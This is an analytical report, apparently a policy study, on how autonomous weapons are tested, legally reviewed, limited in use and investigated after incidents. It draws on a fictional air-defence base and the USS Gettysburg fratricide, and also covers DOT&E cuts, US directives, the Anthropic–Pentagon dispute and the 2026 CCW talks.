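| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 days | Up to 10 a month |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 years | Up to 1 a month |
| Below 1 in 120,000 | About 359,500 | 49 years | Up to 1 a year |

Software that passes the first test could therefore still attack ten friendly aircraft a month. Its error rate might be far lower than that, but the test can't show it. "95 per cent confidence" means that if the error rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, no more than one such test in 20 would end without an error. It doesn't mean that the software has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

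Good software can also fail the test. If the true error rate were 1 in 2,000, twice as good as the claim, the software would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 passes without a mistake. Testers can allow for this by accepting one error, but they must decide to do so before testing begins, and they would then need about 4,740 passes. Repeated attempts make the test easier to pass. If a manufacturer submitted ten versions that each had an error rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one would pass.

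The base could collect passes much faster by disconnecting the launchers and letting the software label ordinary traffic. With 10,000 friendly passes a month, it would have 2,995 in nine days and 29,956 in three months. But these passes would not be independent, because the same pilots fly the same routes and the weather can stay the same for days. If an error depends mainly on the day's conditions, nine days of passes are closer to nine trials than to 2,995. Even 30 days without an error would show only that fewer than about one day in ten produces errors. Ordinary traffic would also include few damaged aircraft with IFF sets that have failed, which are among the aircraft most at risk.

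### When the count no longer applies

A move to a new theatre can invalidate the result even if the software stays the same. Suppose 5 per cent of the 2,995 test passes took place in heavy rain. Those roughly 150 passes, all without an error, support only a claim that the error rate in rain is below 2 per cent. If the base then sends the launchers somewhere with 60 per cent of its flights in rain, the evidence is consistent with up to 120 false alarms a month from those flights alone (6,000 × 0.02). This problem is called distribution shift, and the overall count of passes does not reveal it. Testers who know where the launchers may go can fly more passes in those conditions, but they need to count the passes for each condition separately.

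Tests passed before a software update may not count as evidence about the updated system. If programmers change one written rule, they can sometimes show which labels the change could affect and retest only those. Retraining a classifier, however, may alter all of its numbers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, warns that even the same training data can produce different models in different training runs. Strictly, then, none of the earlier passes count for a retrained classifier.

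A force that updates its software every month could never complete a four-year trial of any version, but replaying recordings can recover some of the lost evidence. If the base stored the radar and camera data from the original passes, it could run them through the new version within hours. The developers must not have used those recordings to improve the software, because it could then perform better on them than on new data. Recordings also cannot show how pilots would react to the new version.

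### What different tests can establish

Only a live trial brings together the real weapon, real weather and a real crew, so it can expose faults that nobody thought to simulate. But live trials are slow, expensive and limited by safety rules. The US Navy uses an uncrewed vessel, the Self-Defense Test Ship, to test close-in defence against missiles without risking a crew, but the ship is near the end of its life. The US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Navy decide whether to keep this capability, and the Navy partly agreed.

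The newest weapons have the fewest places for live trials. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), calls for long overland corridors for hypersonic missiles and better safety equipment on laser ranges. The US Missile Defense Agency did not use a hypersonic target in a flight mission until fiscal 2025. Uncrewed weapons might be easier to test because a crash endangers fewer people. CNAS (2025) recommends that test safety rules take account of this lower risk.

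The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon and FAA have successful counterdrone laser trial run* describes a trial of a counter-drone laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. It reports the manufacturer's statement that the laser hit stationary and flying targets, shut itself off when a pre-firing check failed, and did no harm to civilian aircraft in controlled scenarios. The trial is good evidence that the shutoff can work, but testers would need to record the results of many attempts under varied conditions to learn how often it fails.

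Simulation is the only practical way to get very large numbers of trials, and it can include situations that no range could reproduce. According to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, a simulator made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible because it could surround the aircraft with more threats than testers could assemble in the open air. But every run depends on the same model. If its programmers left out ice on a camera lens, a million simulated passes would produce a very precise error rate that didn't account for ice.

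Testers can check a simulator by having it predict the results of upcoming live trials. A new weapon has few live results to compare, and information about the enemy may be just as scarce. Recent American programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. The test office also warns that rivals are developing weapons faster than its specialists can build validated models of them.

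Testers can also try to make the software fail. They might change one measurement at a time until the label changes, combine conditions that are each harmless alone, or give the same data to two versions and look for differences in their output. This is the fastest way to find faults, but 50 errors in 1,000 attempts would not imply a 5 per cent failure rate in service, because the testers chose the hardest cases they could find. If they found no errors in 1,000 attempts, some could still exist, since another team might think of better tests. For a weapon that will face an intelligent enemy, these attempts may still be more informative than a long series of successful routine tests, because the enemy will be looking for the same weaknesses.

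Run-time monitoring continues after the weapon enters service. A second, simpler program checks the first and intervenes when it exceeds a limit. At the air base, the monitor might hold fire if a launcher attacked two aircraft within a minute in the corridor for returning flights. It could act on this suspicious pattern without determining whether the aircraft had been labelled correctly. But it would not stop the first wrong launch, and it could respond only to patterns that its programmers had anticipated. Its records also provide the first data from the conditions in which the weapon is actually used.

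These methods are most useful in combination, though none can measure the failure rate in combat before the system has been used there. Deliberate provocation and simulation can identify conditions in which the system might fail, and testers can run their few live trials in those conditions instead of repeating trials in clear weather. If the live results differ from the simulator's predictions, testers should put little trust in its results, however many runs it has made, until its programmers can explain the difference. Once the system is in service, the monitor can check whether conditions match those of the tests.

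### Official guidance on testing learned software

The American manual on operational testing now covers much of this. It requires a separate set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see, so that they cannot adjust their software to pass. The set must include unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs, and it should grow over time. The manual also requires testers to evaluate the classifier together with the weapon and its crew, and to keep testing after the system enters service.

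But the manual excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The department plans to add both when test methods mature. Until then, a drone swarm that learned its tactics by playing against itself in a simulator would fall outside the manual, even though its behaviour might be harder to predict than an ordinary classifier's.

Two Department of Defense guidebooks cover the earlier tests, done during development. They are the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). The second warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too vague or inconsistent to test, and that "black box" components may perform in unknown ways in scenarios that testers have not tried.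 It also notes that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety to designers, developers and testers. It recommends methods such as STPA, simulation, adversarial testing and run-time assurance, but these recommendations are not binding, and a programme manager short of time can ignore them.

### What the official test reports found

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether such testing happens. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had reached troops without proper testing. The armed services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the test plans, judges whether the tests were adequate and reports to Congress.

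DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems of all kinds, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four, much as in the previous nine years. Reasons for the lower ratings included early fielding without operational tests, and tests of equipment that differed from what the troops received. In ten of its 28 system reports, the office lacked enough data to reach full conclusions. It judged four of 11 systems (36 per cent) fully effective, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years, but with so few systems the drop could easily be due to chance.

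A new weapon can be deployed before its testing is finished, as one of the Army's lasers was. According to DOT&E's *Directed Energy Maneuver-Short Range Air Defense (DE M-SHORAD)*, the Army sent four armoured vehicles with 50-kilowatt lasers overseas in February 2024. The vehicles had passed acceptance tests, but DOT&E did not begin oversight until March. DOT&E planned a report on this early fielding but dropped it because the Army had decided not to continue the programme. The Army is nevertheless using the prototypes to help it decide on the next laser. Sending them abroad may have taught the Army more than another year on a range would have, but without the report outsiders have much less opportunity to learn from the deployment.

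### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut to DOT&E. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), argued that the office's "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" slowed the delivery of good weapons to the troops. Hegseth estimated that the cut would save $300 million a year.

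Hegseth's order to reorganise the Pentagon's testing office cut its civilian positions from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave a lower starting figure of 94 staff, including military personnel. Some positions have since been restored, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 authorised civilian positions in January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some programmes had ended or merged with others.

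Former senior defence officials accepted that the cut could speed up fielding but warned that the Pentagon would lose critical independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. A year later, GAO found that the cut had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff had to take on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and lost access to test data for about two months. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

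Fast-track programmes are a particular concern because they are a growing share of the Pentagon's purchases. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that DOT&E oversaw 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million to expand this work. DOT&E staff told GAO they feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid some tests.

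The staff who gave these warnings had lost colleagues and had an interest in getting them back. Nobody has yet published a case in which a weapon failed because of the cut. The steady adequacy figures for fiscal 2025 do not show that the cut was harmless, because it came eight months into the fiscal year, after many of the tests had begun. The case for the cut has less support. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter from members of Congress complaining that the Pentagon had still not provided any analysis to justify the cut. Some of the work may well have been redundant, but DOT&E itself reports that measuring the risk of AI systems requires more expertise in software and data analysis. Losing specialists while learned software spreads to more weapons makes it harder to catch unsupported safety scores.

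The public also has less access to test results. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this would strengthen "operational security", according to POGO, a watchdog group that has republished the reports. These reports were already unclassified, and the law requires an unclassified version, although some test results would help an enemy. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that congressional leaders were demanding an explanation. In November, after President Trump ordered the Pentagon's main AI office to be renamed, experts urged it to publish more of the information it used to supply, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

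## Deciding whether to field the system, and within what limits

Tests reduce the uncertainty about a weapon but never remove it, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. In the United States, lawyers check that the weapon is lawful, senior officials review the evidence, a named official accepts the remaining risk, and commanders decide where and when to use the weapon. Any of them can refuse the weapon or approve it within limits. Limited approval is often the better choice when the evidence covers only some conditions.

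### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This duty applies whether a state studies, develops, buys or adopts the weapon, so a country that buys a drone abroad must carry out its own review, though it can use the manufacturer's data. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its policy has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974.

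Reviewers consider how the army expects to use the weapon, not every way it could fail. Failures matter to them mainly because a commander must be able to direct an attack at a military target and limit its effects, and nobody can do that with a weapon whose errors are unpredictable. For a learned classifier, they need to know how often it labels civilian objects as military, and they can approve it only for the conditions tested.

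A weapon can pass this review and still be unsafe. The law of war mainly protects civilians and people who are wounded, captured or surrendering, so a base-defence system that endangered only friendly military crews might be lawful. States also don't have to publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them.

### The American policy review

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, requires officials to consider failure. According to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding unless it is exempt. The reviewers are the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined by the department's head of research before development and its head of acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review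 if the military need is urgent.

*DoD Directive 3000.09* requires a weapon to have proved reliable, effective and suitable under realistic conditions. Officials also need evidence that it will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or get an operator's input. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but no major new limits.

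The fictional air base would probably not need the senior review. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack. The exemption makes sense for the automatic guns that navies have used for decades, but the base's launchers are new, and a fault they all share could cause 240 wrong launches in 30 seconds. The base would still need a legal review and tests. Its commanders could also ask for the senior review, and the damage potential is a good reason to do so.

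Officials who carry out the review have to decide whether operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase has no formal definition, and according to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. Britain instead requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for judgement, care and clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. An assessor can make any of these phrases testable by replacing it with a time budget and a minimum share of planted errors that the crew must catch.

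The January 2023 text of the directive was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). President Trump's deadline for an update passed on 3 September, and his June memorandum ordered yearly reviews from then on, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. Anyone applying the directive should therefore check which version governs their system.

CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. This would help prevent the mistake of approving each part of a combined system separately. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the directive would place AI agents that plan operations and propose actions to a commander. Even if such an agent never fires a weapon, it could determine which targets the commander considers.

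### When a software change should reopen the reviews

Under the directive, a software change can require a new senior review as well as new tests. A variant of an approved weapon needs such a review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the original's. But a programme office under pressure can describe almost any update as too minor to count as substantial. Article 36 contains no explicit rule for updates, though an update that lets a weapon attack new kinds of target arguably creates a new weapon.

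An army that updates its software every month can't repeat both testing and legal review each time, but it could agree in advance that certain changes always require both. These should include any change to what the weapon can attack, where it can operate or how people can stop it. A retrained classifier should at least go back to the testers, and to the lawyers too if it mislabels civilian objects more often than the approved version.

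The harm a fault could do matters as much as the accuracy of the labels. Suppose an update lets the air base's launchers fire every 3 seconds instead of every 5. The labels stay the same, but one faulty launcher now makes ten wrong launches in 30 seconds instead of six.

Engineers should also compare each update with the version that officials approved, not just with the previous month's version. If ten updates each raise the rate of wrong labels by a tenth, each increase looks small, but the final rate is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the approved rate.

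### Choosing limits on use

Officials who are unsure about a system can limit what it does without a person's approval. The table uses the air base's figures, in which the software assesses 10,000 friendly and 20 hostile passes a month and wrongly labels ten of the friendly ones as hostile. Each row applies only one limit.

| Limit on automatic fire | Failure it contains | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
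| Area: only the quarter of the sky facing the border, which a tenth of friendly flights cross | Wrong labels that could lead to automatic fire fall from ten a month to one | If 30 per cent of hostile drones come from elsewhere, six a month need a person's approval |
| Duration: only during raids, when 5 per cent of friendly flights pass | Such labels fall to one every two months | The base depends on early warning of each raid |
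| Target type: only objects too small to carry a crew | Attacks on friendly pilots | Enemy aircraft with crews need approval, however fast they approach |
| Number: two launches per launcher, then a person must confirm | A fully shared fault causes 80 wrong launches instead of 240 | In a raid of 100 drones, at least 20 have to wait for confirmation |
| Lost link: firing stops after 15 seconds without a signal | A launcher that develops a fault just as the link fails makes three wrong launches instead of 12 | Jamming or a cut cable can silence the defence |

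A cap on launches works even if the software is wrong about everything, as long as something other than the software counts the launches. The limit on target type is weaker because it depends on the system measuring an object's size correctly. If that measurement comes from the same classifier that misidentified the object, the limit adds little protection.

An enemy will also look for the limits set on the system. Once hostile pilots learn that firing toward one side of the base requires human approval, they may approach from that side, and the drawback in the first row will grow. Commanders can change the approval area from day to day, but friendly pilots then have more to remember.

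For a weapon that moves, limits on area and duration have to be set together. A drone that searches for two hours can travel far from where its operators checked for civilians, and their information gets older as it flies. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what a weapon strikes, or when and where. If a drone is limited to searching one stretch of empty road for ten minutes, its users still do not know which vehicle it will hit, but they know much better what else could be there. The drawback is that the enemy may not use that road in those ten minutes.

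### When automatic fire is worth its errors

A limit can change the answer from no to yes. Suppose automatic fire stops 95 per cent of hostile drones at the base, while waiting for a person to approve each launch stops 75 per cent. Suppose also that people refuse every wrong launch, and that the base's commanders consider an attack on a friendly aircraft three times as bad as a drone getting through. Automatic fire is then worth its errors only above a certain number of hostile passes:

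Hostile passes a month = wrong attacks avoided by approval × 3 ÷ extra share of drones stopped

= 10 × 3 ÷ 0.20 = 150

With 20 hostile passes a month, the base should keep human approval. If it limits automatic fire to raids, wrong attacks drop to 0.5 a month and the break-even point drops to 7.5 passes. The base should then use automatic fire, assuming nearly all hostile drones come during those hours and the warning arrives in time.

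The result also depends on how often people reject wrong launches. If they approved half of them, human approval would prevent only five a month, and unrestricted automatic fire would be worthwhile above 75 hostile passes. The factor of three is a moral judgement, which commanders should state openly so that others can challenge it. The formula uses only averages, so it leaves out the danger that all 40 launchers fail at once. The cap on launches should therefore remain even when the formula supports automatic fire.

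### Who accepts the remaining risk

Under American rules, the higher a risk scores on the military safety standard, the more senior the person who must accept it. The service's acquisition executive must accept a "high" risk. A programme executive officer, who runs a group of related programmes, can accept a "serious" one, and the programme manager can accept anything lower. A representative of the people who will use the system must also agree to the acceptance of any high or serious risk.

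Under this arrangement, a fault shared by all 40 launchers at the air base gets a lower score than separate faults do. The less senior official could therefore accept the risk of 240 wrong launches, even though the risk of six would have to go to the more senior one. The base can correct this by sending any hazard that involves several launchers to the more senior official, whatever its score.

Whoever signs the approval should see the limits, the untested conditions and the number of people a single fault could kill. The approval should also have an expiry date, since the enemy and the software will both change. Approval doesn't relieve commanders of their duties. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), those who authorise or operate the weapons must still use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

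### The case for fielding

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that refusing to field them also leads to deaths. Their best example is defence against a massed attack. If 40 drones reach the air base together, a supervisor with 70 seconds has less than two seconds for each. Requiring approval for each one would let many of them through, and the deaths they caused would matter as much as deaths caused by a software error.

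Another benefit is protecting one's own troops. An uncrewed boat or drone can go where a crew would probably die, and one that selects its own targets can keep operating when the enemy jams its radio link. It also doesn't need an operator near the front, where operators are targets.

Supporters also expect fewer civilian deaths. Software doesn't get tired, panic or want revenge, and a more accurate weapon can carry a smaller warhead. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons offered big advantages and could cause less harm. He found no convincing argument for new restrictions. The Zaporizhzhia drone, which reportedly looked for propane tanks at a petrol station, counts against the claim of less harm, though it is evidence about one army's choices more than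 about the technology.

Finally, supporters fear falling behind. In September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to deal with a purchasing system that could not keep pace with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). He had already created a manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to the department's leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In November he issued guidance to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The air base's launchers would be among those weapons.

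The argument from massed attack has the most support because it rests on simple arithmetic about time. The claim about precision is a prediction that could be tested for each system. Fear of falling behind is a reason to test faster and to prepare for a rival's weapons, but a rival's progress does not make one's own software more reliable.

### The case for waiting or prohibition

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It would allow other autonomous weapons, but only to attack "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

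The limit on objects is needed because some objects are lawful targets only at certain times. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stops being one when they get off. Software trained to recognise the bus can't be relied on to detect who is aboard, whereas a tank remains military. The limit would allow the air base's software to fire at attack drones, but it would have barred the drone in Zaporizhzhia from searching for propane tanks.

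The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender may look much like one who is fighting. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, criminals and armed groups. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), its legal adviser Georgia Hinds says that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is morally unacceptable, however much the technology improves. She also points out that nobody can hold a machine accountable, so commanders remain responsible.

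The campaign Stop Killer Robots, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), agrees that weapons that target people should be banned and wants binding rules after one year of negotiation. It argues for haste because armies already use autonomous weapons, and rules are harder to agree on once many states depend on these weapons.

Supporters and critics disagree on several factual questions. One is whether software makes fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers in the same conditions. Supporters tend to compare a well-tested machine with a frightened soldier, while critics compare a machine in unfamiliar conditions with a careful soldier. A fair comparison would give software and soldiers the same sensor data and the same time to decide, and would include wounded and surrendering people. Another question is whether supervisors can catch errors. If they can't, requiring approval offers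 less protection than critics hope, and supervision offers less than many supporters promise.

Supporters and critics also disagree about whether limits will last. A desperate army may extend a ten-minute search window to an hour, or could remove the limit by changing a few lines of software. This supports the ICRC's preference for legal rules, though a desperate army may break those too. Hinds's moral objection would still apply even if supporters were right about all these questions.

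The case for fielding within strict limits is stronger for weapons that defend a base against drones, while the case for waiting is stronger for weapons that hunt people or search populated areas. Errors by these weapons would kill civilians, and evidence that software can avoid such errors is missing.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, the reliability of current AI became an issue in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that, among other things, the Pentagon would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough for this, although he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital for defence. The government refused any restrictions beyond the law and designated the company a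 supply-chain risk.

Some evidence supports Amodei on reliability. Jensen and colleagues found that models often gave different answers when asked the same crisis question repeatedly, though the experiment tested advice, not target recognition. The Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI does not yet cover generative models like Claude, so officials would have no standard method for showing that one was safe in a weapon. But a supplier's general warning can't settle the matter for every use. Officials would need far less evidence to field a model that only sorted maintenance reports for a drone fleet than to field one that chose the drones' targets.

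The government and Anthropic also disagree about who may decide. The government argues that elected leaders and the commanders under them answer for military decisions, and that a company should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Anthropic argues that a manufacturer may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the company's designation as a supply chain risk, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

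Neither ruling settles whether the model is reliable enough. Officials reviewing a weapon should therefore treat a supplier's warning as evidence about how the model might fail, even if the supplier has no right to forbid its use. They should also find out whether the supplier can change the model after approval, since a change could invalidate the tests.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

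States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The December 2025 *Rolling text* from a group of government experts (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target. This description suits a combined system because it covers the software and the weapon together.

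The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. That same day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported doubts about whether the group could agree. The report contains elements of a possible agreement on human judgement and control, responsibility, and reducing risks throughout a weapon's life. The ICRC had praised an earlier draft for requiring realistic tests and adequately predictable targeting. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

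The treaty's members then met for a review conference from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to Jurist. Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda and argued that existing law was enough. The United States preferred voluntary rules and proposed discussing them for five years, NPR reports. The conference decides by consensus, so either country could block the proposal.

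*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, a draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold's publisher campaigns for a treaty, but Jurist and NPR report the same outcome.

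The mandate that states adopted requires the expert group to work out an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, drafting the provisions and recommending whether they should form a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. No state has to limit, test or disclose a weapon in the meantime, and any state can still block the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

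The law of war and Article 36 still apply to AI weapons, so NPR goes too far in describing them as unregulated for the next two years. But this process will not produce a new international standard for testing or limiting them before 2028, so national reviews will have to set the tests and limits.

Supporters of a treaty could try to bypass the veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of its members, currently 65, can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. By August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That is one more than required, though some might hesitate to proceed against American and Russian opposition. Neither country would have to join the resulting agreement.

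### What rivals could do together

Rivals can reduce some dangers without agreeing on limits, through confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, distinguish these measures, which rely on openness and cooperation, from arms control. They use a Cold War treaty to show why limits on AI are so hard to check. Inspectors under that treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No instrument can do the same for software, and an army could install a different version an hour after the inspectors left.

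States can agree to notify each other of incidents without inspecting each other's systems. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and to announce some missile launches in advance. A similar agreement could cover autonomous weapons that cross a border, fire without authorisation or stop responding to their operators.

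A call to stop the neighbour's battery would have to come quickly. In March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, and did not publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later. Nobody died and Pakistan did not retaliate, but an automated battery would have responded before the acknowledgement. If the fictional air base and its neighbour were doubling their salvos every 20 seconds, a call that stopped the neighbour's battery after one minute would limit the base to 30 launches, but after three minutes the base would already have fired all its interceptors.

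Advance notice would therefore help more than a later explanation. The base could tell its neighbour when it would switch to automatic fire and which area its interceptors would stay within. The neighbour could then set its software to ignore launches inside that area. This would require the base to reveal part of its defence plan and the neighbour to accept the risk that an attack might begin there. They could start with a small area and a short period, and use a direct line staffed by officers with the authority to halt their own side's launchers.

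A state might also falsely describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Reporting small, harmless incidents would make later reports easier to believe, because the other side could compare each report with its own radar records.

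## Investigating incidents after fielding

An army has to find out what happened in an incident before it can report it to a neighbour or prevent the next one. Investigators usually learn within hours who fired. But if the same software would give another crew the same wrong label, replacing the first crew won't prevent a second accident. Investigators may still be tempted to look no further than the person who fired, because that person's mistake is real and easy to describe.

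### The steps of an investigation

Suppose a launcher at the fictional air base fires at a friendly transport aircraft. Before anyone restarts the launcher, investigators should copy its logs, the exact version of the software, the radar and IFF recordings, and the voice traffic. If the developers retrain the classifier without keeping a copy, the new version may not repeat the mistake, and nobody will be able to study the old one.

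The final report may take months, and the other 39 launchers run the same software. The base should require human approval for their launches until engineers know whether those launchers have the same fault.

Investigators then build a single timeline of what each sensor measured, what the software output, what each screen displayed and what each person believed. They may find that the radar tracked the aircraft correctly, the software mislabelled it, and the supervisor was looking at a different screen.

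Replaying the recordings through the saved software shows whether it repeats the mistake. If it does, engineers can change one input at a time, for instance by adding the IFF reply that never arrived, until the label changes. If it doesn't, the cause may be a timing problem, a hardware fault or something nobody recorded. A replay can't show what the supervisor would have done with better information.

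Finally, investigators list the earlier decisions that could have changed the outcome. For each one, they ask who could have acted differently, what that person knew and how much time they had. Hindsight makes warnings look obvious, so they include a decision only if somebody could have recognised the problem at the time. The list should cover decisions by the crew and by the people who accepted the software, set the training schedule and wrote the handover routine.

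### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 fighter from the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser carried Aegis, an automated air defence system that the Navy had used for years. The captain decided to fire, so this was not a failure of an autonomous weapon. But the Navy later released its investigation, with many passages blacked out, and few accidents with newer weapons have as detailed a public record.

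The carrier, USS Harry S. Truman, and its escorts had entered the Red Sea on 14 December, and the Gettysburg followed on the 18th. On the evening of 21 December, the group launched its first strike on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles.

The timeline below combines three accounts of the Navy's findings. *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, a study by Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, gives the most detailed chronology. The other two accounts are from Marine Corps Times and The War Zone (*How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Times are in GMT, three hours behind Red Sea time, so the date differs from the local date.

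| Time | What happened | What could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding weeks | The ship's IFF equipment and data link kept failing | Repairs, or a rule requiring other proof of identity |
| Before the strike | The ship's air defence staff apparently missed the rehearsal and had only a few printed slides | A full briefing on where friendly jets would be |
| 6.15 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | The ship lost Link 16, the network that shares positions between ships and aircraft | Checking by voice which jets were still flying |
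| Until shortly before the launches | The ship reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land | Rechecking every aircraft once full coverage returned |
| 11.23 p.m. | The crew detected two returning jets and took them for cruise missiles | A call to the carrier |
| About 11.25 p.m. | The ship fired at the first jet, and at the second about 40 seconds later | An order from the carrier to hold fire |
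| Until about 11.30 p.m. | The officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to stop | The same order, before the crew could fire again |

The ship's log recorded an average of 11 IFF failures a day in the week before the accident. According to Shukla, the equipment failed five more times in the last five hours, and the crew reset it each time without telling the strike group. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators did not know about the fault. They thought all friendly aircraft had landed. A jet that gave no IFF reply therefore looked like a missile. The air base software's rule has the same flaw, because it treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility.

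The first jet had descended to about 2,000 feet and checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. One part of the strike group was guiding it in to land while another identified it as a cruise missile. The jet's crew saw the interceptor rise from the cruiser and assumed its target was a drone until it turned towards them.

The pilot of the second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. AP instead reported that the ship stopped this missile shortly before impact. The accounts that quote the aircrew are more convincing, because they describe the missile's motor burning out and the jet shaking as the missile passed. The difference matters to an assessor because, if the ship had stopped the missile, a late abort would have worked.

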